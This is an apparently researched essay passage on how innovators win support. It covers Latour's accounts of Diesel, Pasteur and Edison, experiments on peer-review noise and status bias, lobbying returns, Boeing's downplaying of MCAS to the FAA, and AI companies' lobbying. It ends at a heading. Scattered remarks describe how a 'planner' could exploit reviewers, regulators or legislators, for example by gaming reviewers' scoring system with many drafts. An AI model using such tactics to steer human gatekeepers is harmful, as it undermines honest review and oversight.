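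Szilard influenced the generals without manipulating them, by the definitions used here, provided that he believed what he told them. The possibility of a German bomb was relevant to their decision, whatever he stood to gain. The car company's case is harder to judge. The directors made an informed choice if the researchers told them at each step how far they still were from building a car. But if the method worked only because the directors lost track of this, the researchers manipulated them, even if every statement about electrodes was correct.

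*Science in Action* judges all these methods alike, by how well they recruit and hold people. Reviewers disagreed about this approach. Gieryn, in *An Adept and Amusing Analysis of Science*, welcomed its attention to how researchers persuade people and gather resources before a fact is established. Olga Amsterdamska and Steven Shapin objected that Latour had reduced science to a contest won by the side with the stronger allies. If science worked that way, careful measurement would differ from flattery only in how many people it won over.

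Latour has a partial answer, because his "allies" include things as well as people. Diesel had Lord Kelvin's good opinion, but his engines still stalled. A side is weak in Latour's sense if it relies on an engine that does not run, so he leaves room for technical quality. But he has no separate word for it, so he can't easily say that a project deserved more or less support than it received.

### Investors, customers and the electric light

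In the cases so far, the makers mostly had to win over sponsors and fellow professionals. Products also need customers, and knowing about them can affect even the smallest parts of a design. In *Networks of Power* (1983), the historian Thomas Hughes portrays Thomas Edison as a builder of systems who planned lamps, generators, cables and meters together with the companies that would finance and run them. Edison wanted to sell light at a price that could compete with gas, but the cost of copper for the cables threatened to make that impossible.

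Using less copper meant raising the voltage, which required a carbon filament with higher resistance. As a simplified example, a 100-watt lamp draws 2 amperes at 50 volts but only 1 at 100 volts. The power lost in a cable is the square of the current times the cable's resistance, so halving the current allows four times the resistance for the same loss. A cable of the same length then needs only a quarter of the copper. But the lamp must have a resistance of 100 ohms at 100 volts, instead of 25 at 50 volts. Edison had to keep the cost of copper low to compete with the price of gas, so he looked for a high-resistance filament, while many of his rivals worked with low resistance.

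John Law, a sociologist who worked closely with Callon and Latour, calls this kind of work *heterogeneous engineering*. His main example is the Portuguese voyages of the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, whose organisers had to combine hulls, sails, winds, currents, sailors and methods of navigation into something that would reach India and come back. Edison's calculation shows that the human considerations in such work may reach a designer in a very simple form. The filament's designer needed a target for its resistance, and could have worked to it without knowing anything about the people who bought gas.

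In *When Innovations Meet Institutions* (2001), Andrew Hargadon and Yellowlees Douglas argue that Edison deliberately made electric light resemble gas. He buried his cables as gas companies buried their mains, although hanging them from poles would have been cheaper. He charged by meter, and his lamps were about as bright as a gas jet. Customers and city officials already understood how gas worked and how to pay for it, so they had less to learn. A designer who cared only about the best light for the money might have chosen differently, though burying the cables also had safety advantages.

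As Latour tells it, George Eastman had no widespread habit of photography to build on. He could sell his plates and paper only to a few well-equipped amateurs who worked in laboratories at home. He then imagined a market of everyone between the ages of 6 and 96, and set out to make a camera cheap and easy enough for all of them. The company's slogan was "You press the button, we do the rest." The rest included salesmen, machines for making long strips of film, and people to work out how to make the coating stick. Eastman's company employed more people who understood photography, so its customers didn't need to know as much about it.

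Latour's *Aramis, or the Love of Technology* (1996) investigates why an automatic transport system that engineers in Paris developed from about 1970 to 1987 never went into service. Its small cars were meant to travel together without physical couplings, then separate so that passengers could reach their destinations without changing. Many organisations supported Aramis at one time or another. Latour argues that it failed because the partners kept the central idea fixed instead of renegotiating it as politics and the needs of the transport network changed. This explanation is hard to test. The partners could have bargained away the electronic coupling, which was difficult and expensive, but that might have left them with an ordinary small metro, and it isn't obvious that this would have counted as saving Aramis.

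### Whether support can replace quality

In most of these cases, winning support was part of the technical work. MAN supplied Diesel with machine tools, engineers and thirty years of experience making pistons and valves. The vets taught Pasteur how anthrax behaved in the field, and the agricultural societies gave him somewhere to show that the vaccine worked on a farm. Both men would have had a worse product without this help.

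But support did not make up for a product that failed. Koch had an enthusiastic audience in Berlin, but he did not have a vaccine. The scallop biologists had persuaded their colleagues, the delegates and their funders, but the collectors then turned out to be empty. Support gave them another season, which can be valuable if more work will correct the fault, as it did with Diesel's engine.

The cases are less useful for judging how often good work fails because nobody supports it. Callon and Latour wrote about projects that had attracted enough attention to leave a record, and we can't test how an equally good microbiologist would have done in 1881 without visiting a farm. Latour does mention the physiologist Claude Bernard, who kept his distance from such interests. He says Bernard's laboratory was insulated in the way that Pasteur's would have been if Pasteur had failed to attract farmers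 and hygienists. Bernard still became one of the most admired scientists in France, but he succeeded among other scientists and did not need farmers to change what they did.

These histories also don't establish that the person with the technical idea has to win people over. Edison and Pasteur did a great deal of both technical work and persuasion, which is one reason they became famous and historians write about them. Mead's report spread largely because Boas and his allies needed it for their own argument. Diesel persuaded the licensees himself, but he lost them when the engines broke down. They came back after MAN's engineers, whose names hardly anyone remembers, produced an engine that worked.

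## What moves reviewers and funders besides quality

Researchers can test what sways reviewers by sending one paper or grant proposal to two committees, or by showing it to some reviewers under a famous name and to others under an unknown one. These experiments, together with statistical studies of past decisions, point to three influences besides quality. *Noise* is variation that an applicant cannot predict, as when two committees disagree about the same paper. *Status bias* is a change in the verdict caused by the author's reputation. A *presentation effect* is a change caused by how the applicant describes the work. The distinction matters because an applicant can do little about noise except try again, but one who understands reviewers can benefit from status bias and presentation effects.

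### From submission to cut-off

Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues ran the 2021 review process for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and describe it in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). Authors submitted 9,122 papers. By August, nearly every paper still under review had at least three reviews. Reviewers scored each paper from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written it. Authors had a week to respond, and then the reviewers discussed the paper. An area chair recommended a decision, and more senior chairs compared recommendations and discussed the borderline cases. The conference accepted about a quarter of the papers.

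Grant review at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, works similarly. As Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021) explain in *When zero may not be zero*, a few assigned reviewers score each application from 1 (best) to 9 (worst). Only the more promising applications reach a panel, which discusses them and gives the scores that inform the funding decision. Grant reviewers usually know who is applying, and many funders ask them to judge the applicant as well as the idea.

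Factors other than quality can affect each step of a review. A paper or proposal may go to a generous reviewer or a harsh one. The names on the front page may affect how much the reviewer trusts the results, and the wording may affect how well the reviewer understands them. In a panel discussion, one confident member may persuade the others. Funders then apply a cut-off, so a small difference in scores can decide whether a proposal gets a grant.

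### One paper, two committees

In 2014 the chairs of NeurIPS sent about a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, report that the committees disagreed on 43 (26%) of the 166 papers that completed the process. Beygelzimer and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. Ninety-nine passed both committees, 580 passed neither, and 203 (23%) passed only one. Committees that accepted the same share of papers at random would have disagreed on about 35%.

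The same results look much worse if the hundreds of papers that both committees rejected are left out. Of the papers that one committee accepted in 2021, the other rejected 50.6%. Many of the split decisions were close. The overall disagreement rate falls to 16% if a paper that one area chair marked as a possible rejection counts as agreeing with the other committee's rejection, and likewise for possible acceptances. In other cases, one committee found a serious fault, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed. The paper's quality mattered in those cases, but whether anyone noticed the fault was partly luck.

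Cortes and Lawrence used about 6,000 scores from 2014 to estimate where the disagreement came from. They treated each score as the sum of three parts:

score = quality that all reviewers recognise + the reviewer's general generosity + the reviewer's own opinion of this paper

The variance in review scores was 1.28 for the part reviewers share, 0.24 for differences in their generosity, and 1.27 for the remainder. After correcting for generosity, the shared part makes up 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27), or about half, of the variation. "Quality" here means only what reviewers have in common, so it would include any prejudice they all shared.

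*The Review Lottery* (2026) estimates the noise in reviewing at ICLR, another machine-learning conference, without a second committee, using ordinary review records from 2017 to 2025. When its simulation assumes three reviewers per paper, the predicted disagreement matches the level measured at NeurIPS in 2021.

Applicants who cannot predict reviewers' decisions can improve their chances by resubmitting. If a borderline paper has a 0.3 chance at each of three similar conferences, and the decisions are independent, its chance of getting into at least one is 1 − 0.7³, or about 0.66. For a poor paper with a 0.05 chance each time, it is about 0.14. Cortes and Lawrence traced 680 of the 1,264 papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 and found 427 of them in other conferences or journals. Rejection is still some evidence about a paper's later chances. When two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers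 in a 2021 experiment, a paper rejected by one had a 14.9% chance of being accepted by the other, compared with an average acceptance rate of 22.7% for papers in the experiment.

Disagreement that looks like noise to an applicant may be quite predictable to someone who knows the reviewers. For example, a stable dislike of a certain method would be part of a reviewer's "own opinion" in Cortes and Lawrence's model. An outcome-steering planner could therefore exploit some of the disagreement if it knew who would review the paper or could influence who was chosen. General facts about reviewers would probably not be enough. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) examined 134,991 reviews at four Norwegian funders and found that factors such as experience, expertise and similarity between reviewers were mostly weakly associated with disagreement.

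### How far grant reviewers agree

Pier and colleagues (2018) reported the most pessimistic result on grants. They recreated the NIH process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications, with most reviewers scoring two, and found no agreement about the quality of the same application. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* adds that each reviewer was consistent in converting the number of weaknesses into a score, but the conversion varied widely between reviewers.

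Discussion led reviewers to agree with others on their own panel, but not with other panels. Carnes and Pier's slides on the same project, *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (2017), report agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement between individual reviewers was 0.08 before discussion. Afterwards, agreement within panels rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels was −0.05.

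Erosheva and colleagues object that the NIH had already funded all 25 applications, so Pier and colleagues were asking reviewers to rank proposals that were all good. The usual measure of agreement, inter-rater reliability, is the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between proposals:

reliability = variance between proposals / (variance between proposals + variance between reviewers of the same proposal)

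The reliability of review scores is the share of their variance that comes from differences between proposals rather than disagreement between reviewers. It falls towards zero when the proposals are nearly equal in quality, even if the reviewers are as careful as before. In a sample of 2,076 NIH applications across the full range of quality, Erosheva and colleagues found a reliability of 0.34 for one reviewer. Averaging three reviewers' scores divides the variance from disagreement by three and raises the reliability to 0.61. If the variance between applications were a tenth as large and the reviewers were unchanged, the reliability for one reviewer would fall from 0.34 to about 0.05.

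The results for the NIH sample were similar. When Erosheva and colleagues kept only the best-scoring two-thirds of applications, the estimated reliability was zero. That comparison may exaggerate the effect, because they selected applications using the same scores whose agreement they then measured, whereas the applications in Pier and colleagues' experiment had been through a separate, earlier review. Still, reviewers can tell weak applications from strong ones better than they can rank the strong ones. Similarly, in *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application was fundable for 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the top ones.

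Reviewers sometimes agree closely. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found high agreement among the experts who assessed proposals for a large European fellowship programme, even before they met to discuss them.

### Whether scores predict later impact

Reviewers can agree and still be wrong, so some researchers compare scores with how the work fared later. Cortes and Lawrence counted citations about seven years after the 2014 conference. Among accepted papers, the correlation between review scores and citations (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. Among the rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. They concluded that reviewers were better at identifying poor papers than good ones. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted papers.

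These results are correlational, and citations are an imperfect measure of value. Accepted papers also cover a narrow range of scores, which makes any correlation harder to detect. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* has the same limitation, since only funded grants produce results to compare.

The better counter-evidence comes from applications on both sides of a cut-off. In *The Matthew effect in science funding*, Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) found that young Dutch scientists whom reviewers ranked higher had more publications and citations both before and after the competition. Reviewers may have been rewarding people who already had strong records, but their scores still helped predict later work, so an applicant with a better project and record would usually have a better chance.

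### A famous name on the same paper

In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) tested status bias with a finance paper by two of them, Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua. Smith had won the Nobel prize in economics and had about 54,000 citations, while Inoua was an early-career researcher with 42. They worked at the same institute, so differences in affiliation could not affect the reviews, and the paper was not online. The editor of a finance journal invited more than 3,300 researchers to review it. Each saw a version that named only Smith, only Inoua, or neither.

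The cleanest comparison involves 313 reviewers whose invitations named no author. They learned the author's name, if the paper gave one, only when they opened it. The table shows their recommendations, rounded to whole percentages.

| Author shown | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 65% | 25% | 8% | 2% |
| None | 48% | 28% | 22% | 2% |
| Smith | 23% | 19% | 38% | 21% |

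The experiment assigned the names and held the text constant, so the names caused the difference. Smith's name also improved reviewers' ratings of whether the information was new and whether the data supported the conclusions. The text supported its conclusions equally well whoever had written it, though a reviewer might reasonably expect a better paper from a Nobel laureate.

The experiment used only one paper at one journal, and the gap in reputation between the two authors was unusually large. When the invitation also named the author, Smith's advantage remained, but Inoua's disadvantage shrank and was no longer statistically significant, because the people who agreed to review a paper by an unknown author tended to be more lenient. Evidence from other fields is mostly less direct. For instance, *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* compared 71 computer science conferences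 and found fewer papers by newcomers where reviewers could see authors' names. That is a correlation, and conferences that hide names may differ in other ways.

A planner with only a crude model of reviewers could use this effect by recruiting a well-known co-author and making that person the contact for the paper. This deceives reviewers if the co-author did no work. Even when the co-author did real work and the name is accurate information, reviewers may give it too much weight. Hiding names from reviewers prevents both problems if they cannot find the paper online.

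### What winning once does to the next application

Status can also build up over a career. Bol and colleagues studied a Dutch programme that ranks early-career applicants and gives €250,000 to each applicant above a cut-off. They compared applicants just above the cut-off with those just below it. The two groups had almost the same scores, so chance largely decided who got the grant, and the comparison comes close to an experiment.

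Of the applicants who narrowly won a grant, 26% later won a mid-career grant from the same programme, compared with 10% of those who narrowly lost. After eight years the winners had received about €180,000 more on average than the losers, not counting the original grant. They were also more likely to have become full professors (28%, compared with 19%). Yet winning produced no visible increase in publications or citations.

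Part of the gap arose because 59% of the narrow winners applied for the mid-career grant and only 40% of the losers did. If the losers had applied as often as the winners, with their own success rate of about one in four, roughly 15% of them would have won, which would close less than a third of the gap. The rest came from the winners' higher success rate when they applied, about 44%. The comparison of success rates is less secure, because the losers who applied were not a random group. *Early-career setback and future career impact* points out that failure may drive out less determined researchers, so those who remain could be unusually strong.

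Bol and colleagues' design provides good evidence that an early grant causes later funding, but not that reviewers are impressed by the award itself, because winners may have used the time and money to write better proposals. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, a study of British applicants, also found that early grants led to more research income, but no other overall difference in academic output. Women who won grants did gain more citations and influence than women who missed out, so the extra money may have had benefits that the overall figures don't show.

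### Promotional language and AI-written proposals

Applicants can change their presentation more easily than anything else, but the evidence that it affects decisions is weaker. ScienceNews.dk's *The power of words* reports on a study by Brian Uzzi and colleagues of funded and unfunded applications to the NIH, the US National Science Foundation and the Novo Nordisk Foundation. A one-percentage-point increase in the share of promotional words, which stress how new or important an idea is, was associated with 46% higher odds of funding. For an applicant with a 20% chance of funding, 46% higher odds would mean a chance of about 27%.

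Adding such words to a weak proposal might not have this effect. The same study found more promotional language in more innovative proposals, so the words may partly reflect how innovative the ideas are. *Use of Promotional Language in Grant Applications and Grant Success* (2024), which covers 2,439 funded and rejected applications, adjusts for differences between investigators and grants. The adjustment rules out some explanations, but a confident applicant may still write more boldly about a better idea. To separate the effect of the words from the quality of the idea, researchers would have to give reviewers the same proposal with and without the promotional language, much as Huber and colleagues did with names.

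Presentation can also help reviewers judge quality. In the 2014 NeurIPS data, reviewers' confidence in their own assessments predicted an accepted paper's citations better than their quality scores did (a correlation of 0.25, against 0.05). Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear writing made reviewers confident and later made the papers easier to use. An applicant who rewrites a confusing proof influences reviewers by making the work easier to assess.

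AI tools make this kind of rewriting easy. Kellogg Insight's *AI Could Help Researchers Get Funding* reports that proposals that relied more heavily on AI were more likely to win NIH funding and to lead to published papers, though few of those papers became highly influential. This is again a correlation, since researchers who use AI heavily may differ from those who don't. It is also unclear whether AI improved the writing or steered applicants towards safer ideas. The researchers worry that it did steer them, which could lead funders to support more generic projects. If the gain comes only from better prose, it should shrink as more applicants use the same tools, because a funder with a fixed budget cannot reward them all.

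If many reviewers relied on the same AI system to score papers, committees would probably disagree less, but their decisions would not necessarily be better. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that both choose papers by counting references, and so agree with each other but choose badly. When reviewers differ, their mistakes at least don't count against the same kind of paper every time. An applicant with access to the reviewers' system could also test many drafts on it and submit the one that scored highest. Some of what is now noise in the scores would then become an effect of presentation that the applicant could exploit.

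## Regulatory strategy and lobbying by technology firms

A company whose product needs official approval can change the product or try to change the rules it must meet, whereas someone applying for a research grant can change the proposal but usually has to accept the funder's criteria.

Suppose a firm sells ready-made footbridges whose ramps have a slope of 1 in 15, and the permit office rejects anything steeper than 1 in 20. The firm could redesign the ramp. It could also meet the officers before applying and argue that a flat landing halfway up should count in its favour. Its engineers could join the committee that writes the technical standard the office follows, or submit results from trials in which wheelchair users managed the steeper slope. It could pay lobbyists to talk to legislators, give money to candidates who want looser rules, or ask towns that already own its bridges to complain.

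Some of these steps might improve the rule. If the trials are sound, the officers learn something they needed to know. But the firm chooses which trials to submit, and it would profit from a looser rule whether or not the steeper ramp is safe.

### Market and nonmarket strategy

David Baron, a political economist at Stanford University, calls a company's dealings with customers and competitors its *market strategy* and its dealings with governments, activists and the public its *nonmarket strategy*. Baron (1999) models an industry whose regulation depends on a majority vote. Firms compete for sales and also offer legislators support in exchange for their votes. An environmental group may compete for the same votes. A firm's best choice in one contest depends on the other. For example, a manufacturer with unusually clean technology may gain from a strict pollution rule that would hurt its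 rivals.

*A Review of the Nonmarket Strategy Literature* (2016) defines nonmarket strategy as a firm's concerted effort to improve its performance by managing the institutions and society around it. This need not involve lobbying. Baron (2016), in *Strategy beyond Markets*, argues that a firm can also make a challenge from activists or government less likely by regulating itself.

### Uber and regulatory entrepreneurship

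Pollman and Barry (2017), in *Regulatory Entrepreneurship*, study companies for which changing the law is a significant part of the business plan, whereas most firms treat the law as one constraint among many. Tesla, for instance, went public in the United States planning to sell cars directly to drivers, which meant fighting state laws against direct sales. Other companies enter a legal grey area quickly and try to become "too big to ban" before regulators respond. If regulators act, they ask their users to protest. Pollman and Barry think that well-funded, well-connected companies that can grow fast are best placed to do this.

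Uber, the ride-hailing company, is their best-known example. In July 2015 New York's mayor proposed to limit the growth of such services. Uber added a view to its app that showed riders the long waits it said the limit would cause, and invited them to write to the mayor. The city dropped the plan within days but adopted a cap three years later. Riders had a stake in the decision, and a fair forecast would have informed them. If the forecast was exaggerated, Uber was manipulating them to put pressure on the city.

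In May 2016, voters in Austin, Texas, rejected a proposal to exempt Uber's drivers from fingerprint checks, even though Uber and its rival Lyft had spent more than $8 million supporting it. Both companies left the city. They returned a year later, after persuading the state legislature to pass a law that overrode Austin's rules.

*Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption*, by Collier, Dubal and Carter, traces Uber's campaigns through American cities, state legislatures and courts. They find that Uber first disregarded existing taxi rules, and that governments then wrote separate rules for it, largely on terms it liked. Riders and drivers had little independent power in these disputes. They depended on whichever company or taxi group shared their interest at the time, so Uber's ability to mobilise them does not show that it represented them well.

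Legal scholars disagree about whether this is a bad way to make law. *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* (2024) argues that critics have overlooked what governments and the public can learn when a company tests a rule in practice. A city that sees thousands of people using a new service has better evidence about demand than one that only reads a proposal. The city may also find the service harder to refuse, even if the evidence turns out to be bad.

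### The Boeing 737 MAX and pilot training

In 2011 Boeing faced competition from a more fuel-efficient version of Airbus's A320 and believed it had no time to design a new aircraft, so it decided to put larger engines on its existing 737. The 737 sat so low that the engines had to be mounted further forward and higher, which made the nose tend to rise too far in some manoeuvres. Boeing therefore added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the angle between the wing and the oncoming air was too steep.

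The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, has five levels of training for pilots who move to a new version of a plane. Level B can be a lecture or a computer course, while Level E requires a full flight simulator or the aircraft itself. Boeing wanted the 737 MAX to need no more than Level B. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, traces this goal through the programme using internal emails and interviews.

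Boeing had a strong financial reason to limit the extra training 737 pilots would need for the MAX. In December 2011 it agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million for each MAX delivered if Southwest's pilots could not fly the old and new models interchangeably. It would also cover some training costs if the FAA required simulator training. The staff put Boeing's exposure at nearly $400 million, a figure that seems to include planes Southwest had only an option to buy. Simulators were also scarce. In January 2020 American Airlines had one MAX simulator for its 4,200 Boeing 737 pilots.

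Boeing's general manager for the programme and its chief project engineer both gave the staff another reason for the goal, which was safety. They said a pilot might fly the old model in the morning and the new one in the afternoon, and should not have to remember which was which. This is a sensible reason to make the planes alike, but a weaker reason to avoid training pilots on the remaining differences.

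The training goal affected the design. Boeing left out a synthetic airspeed indicator, which would have given pilots another check on their speed, partly because it might have led the FAA to require simulator training. In May 2013 the chief project engineer listed a change caused by MCAS among the risks to Level B. Boeing employees met later that month to discuss MCAS and warned in the minutes that if they emphasised it as a new function, "there may be greater certification and training impact". They decided to use the name MCAS only inside the company and to describe it to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an older system. A Boeing employee whom the FAA had authorised to act on its behalf agreed to the plan.

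Boeing told the committee that it had not hidden MCAS. It said its employees had repeatedly mentioned the system by name to regulators and airlines and had called it new. Boeing's description was also technically correct, since MCAS is part of the speed trim system. But its wording affected what FAA staff examined. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA did not emphasise MCAS in its review because Boeing presented it as a modification that would activate only in limited conditions. An international group of aviation authorities found that Boeing had given information about MCAS in fragments to separate groups of FAA officials, which made it hard for them to see its significance.

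Boeing also had test results that it did not share with the FAA. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result "catastrophic". On 30 March 2016 the programme's leaders approved a redesign that gave MCAS much more power over the aircraft. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew's manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who decided on training did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash.

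In a May 2015 memorandum, the FAA group responsible for training disagreed with Boeing's plan to train pilots without a simulator and listed six new systems that might require more training. The list did not include MCAS. The group provisionally approved Level B training after test flights in August 2016, because the FAA believed Boeing had resolved its concerns. The training it eventually approved took about two hours.

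Boeing then had to keep airlines from adding their own simulator sessions. Its chief technical pilot for the 737 told one airline in June 2017 that it had "absolutely no reason" to require them. In private messages that month, he complained that Lion Air, an Indonesian airline, might want a simulator. He later boasted of the money he saved Boeing by talking customers out of simulator sessions. He and his team had already received a company award, a month after the FAA's provisional approval, for helping develop the Level B training.

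In October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed, killing all 189 people aboard. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed the following March, killing 157. In both cases a faulty sensor made MCAS keep pushing the nose down. Regulators grounded the aircraft worldwide. Boeing redesigned MCAS so that it used two sensors and no longer activated repeatedly, and in January 2020 it recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots.

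It is unclear whether simulator training alone would have prevented the crashes. A session that reproduced an MCAS failure would probably have helped, but planners who did not understand MCAS would not have thought to include one. A safer design would have protected passengers regardless of the pilots' training. Still, the case shows how a firm can win a series of favorable regulatory decisions and have a worse product as a result. If FAA staff had pressed harder on MCAS, they might have exposed a flaw that Boeing needed to fix.

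The criminal cases ended without a conviction. In January 2021 prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States and agreed to defer the case, in a settlement worth more than $2.5 billion. Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Prosecutors charged one of them, the former chief technical pilot, with fraud, but a jury acquitted him in March 2022. In 2024 the Justice Department said Boeing had broken the terms of its settlement. The company agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the plea agreement. The department then made a new agreement not to prosecute, although many of the victims' relatives had wanted a trial, and the judge dismissed the charge in November 2025.

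### Why a tiny change in the odds can pay

Boeing's dealings with the FAA are well documented because two planes crashed. To learn what influence is usually worth, researchers have to study many decisions at once. Kang (2015) did this for energy policy in the 2007–2008 United States Congress, in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*.

Kang tracked individual policies instead of whole bills, because legislators often move a proposal from one bill to another. A solar power tax credit, for example, failed as part of an energy bill but became law as part of the bank rescue. Congress enacted 45 of the 538 policies in her data, or 8.4%. Energy companies and their associations spent about $608 million on lobbying in the two years she studied. She grouped the largest spenders into coal, oil and gas, nuclear, and renewable coalitions, then estimated how much their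 spending had changed each policy's chances of enactment.

On average, lobbying changed the chance of enactment by only 0.054 percentage points. Opposing coalitions partly cancelled out each other's efforts, but this explains only some of the small effect. Even if a coalition had no opponents, spending $3 million would raise a hopeless proposal's chance of enactment by only about 0.05 percentage points. Yet Kang estimated that the coalitions made average returns of 137–152% on their spending.

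These results fit together because the policies were worth so much. If lobbying costs *s* and raises the chance of gaining a policy worth *V* by Δ*p*, the expected return is:

return = (Δp × V − s) / s

Kang estimated that a policy was worth about $802 million to the coal coalition on average, and that the coalition spent about $292,000 on each policy it lobbied over. The table uses rounded figures of $800 million and $300,000, with several hypothetical changes in probability.

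| Change in the chance of enactment | Expected gain | Return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 percentage points | $80,000 | −73% |
| 0.0375 points | $300,000 | 0% |
| 0.1 points | $800,000 | 167% |
| 1 point | $8 million | 2,567% |

The coalition recovers its lobbying costs if the lobbying changes the outcome in about one case in 2,700. Nobody could detect an effect that small by watching a few campaigns, but a planner that cared only about expected value would still pay for the lobbying.

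Opponents of a policy seem to have an advantage. Kang's estimates suggest that $66,000 of lobbying could lower the chance of a policy otherwise certain to pass by 0.4 points, but would raise the chance of one otherwise certain to fail by only 0.017 points. She warns that this gap may disappear under different assumptions about how spending affects the odds. However, she also describes interviews on 98 policy issues by Baumgartner and colleagues, who likewise found that defenders of the status quo have an easier task. Supporters of a change need agreement from every committee and official with a veto, as with the Oakland jobs programme, while opponents need only one of them to block it.

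The estimated returns warrant some caution because lobbying reports do not show what a company spent on each policy. Kang inferred this by assuming that coalitions spend until another dollar would bring in only a dollar of expected benefit, which requires them to know roughly what lobbying achieves. Encouragingly, her model's estimate of the value of a policy aimed at the renewable coalition, $770 million, is close to what similar policies authorised. The 22 policies in her data that were mainly grants and loans for renewable energy, together with five similar ones, authorised an average of $736 million each.

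Kang's model predicts that about 5% of the 78 policies that the coalitions ignored would have become law, but none did. This could be chance, companies may be better at recognising hopeless proposals than the model allows, or lobbying may matter more than she found. She also took the list of proposals as given, so she could not measure lobbying that kept an idea from reaching Congress.

In 2004 Congress let American companies bring home foreign profits at a greatly reduced tax rate for a limited time. Raquel Alexander, Stephen Mazza and Susan Scholz (2009) estimated a much larger return on lobbying for this "tax holiday": companies that had lobbied for it saved more than $220 for every dollar they spent. This calculation counts the whole saving as a result of lobbying, and it covers only a proposal that passed. If the lobbying had raised the chance of the tax holiday by only one percentage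 point, the expected saving would have been about $2.20 per dollar, a return of 120%, which is close to Kang's results.

### Political connections and innovation

High returns to lobbying are not evidence that the firms earning them make better products. Ufuk Akcigit, Salomé Baslandze and Francesca Lotti, in *Connecting to Power* (2023), examined Italian firms that employed local politicians. Market leaders were the most likely to employ them, but produced fewer innovations than their smaller competitors. Connected firms were more likely to survive and grew faster in employment and revenue, but not in productivity.

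Political connections are associated with low innovation, but the causation could go in either direction, since a firm that has run out of ideas may have more reason to hire a politician. The evidence on growth is firmer because the researchers compared firms connected to politicians who narrowly won local elections with firms connected to narrow losers. Connections to the winners helped firms grow. A company that only wants to stay in business can therefore partly make up for the lack of a better product by employing a councillor.

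### Buying votes or helping friends

Economists often describe lobbying as an exchange. In Baron's 1999 model, firms reward legislators for voting the way the firms want. Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff, in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006), propose that lobbyists mostly help legislators who already agree with them. A member of Congress may support dozens of causes but have enough staff to work on only a few. A lobbyist who supplies research, draft text and advice on which colleagues might be persuaded makes one of these causes easier to pursue, so the member works harder on it without changing her position.

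This would explain why lobbyists spend so much time with their allies. Buying an ally's vote would make little sense, because the ally would vote their way anyway. It also fits the research Kang cites, most of which finds that campaign contributions have little effect on how legislators vote. But votes are public and come late in the process. A donor might get more from a line in a draft, or from a committee chair who never schedules a hearing, and neither would appear in a study of votes. Each account could also be true of some legislators.

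The subsidy account gives less cause for alarm about corruption, but it does not imply that lobbying is harmless. A legislator may sincerely support both a safety rule and a tax credit, yet spend her year on the tax credit because its backers sent three good analysts. To help an ally in this way, a lobbyist needs to know what she already wants and has too little time to do, rather than what she would accept for her vote. A planner could learn much of this from public speeches and voting records.

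### AI companies and the rules for AI

AI companies now use most of these methods to influence the rules for their own products. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before. In August 2025, backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future with more than $100 million in commitments. The group spends money on elections and opposes having AI laws that differ from state to state. In February 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour stronger AI safeguards.

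These sums show that the companies think the rules are worth a lot to them, but not what the money achieved, for the same reasons that made the energy lobby hard to study. An outsider also can't easily infer a company's motive from the side it takes. A developer may support a strict rule because the rule reduces a real danger, because its rivals would find compliance harder, or both.

Two Californian bills from 2025 concern who would check AI systems. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI developers. Certified developers would have gained some protection in court if they were later sued over harm. AB 1405 would have made AI auditors enrol with the state and follow standards of conduct. Companies might back such bills because they want competent outside scrutiny, but a developer who can choose among several certifiers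 may prefer a lenient one, and certifiers who depend on developers' fees have a reason to be lenient. Careful checks under SB 813 would therefore have depended heavily on how readily the attorney general withdrew approval from certifiers that passed unsafe systems.

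## Decisions that the law reserves for an accountable person

California's SB 813 would have relied on private organisations to check AI systems. For many other technical decisions, the law requires an *accountable signatory*, a human who approves an act and answers for it. Examples include the engineer who seals the footbridge drawings, a doctor who signs a prescription and a lawyer who signs a court filing.

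How far a signature requirement limits an AI system depends on which act the law blocks without the signature, who may sign, what the signer must have done first, and what the signer risks. For the footbridge, no one may apply for the permit until an engineer has sealed the drawings. Any engineer licensed in that state may seal them, but only if she controlled and supervised the work. If the bridge proves unsafe, she may lose her licence, and injured people may sue her.

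### The engineer's seal

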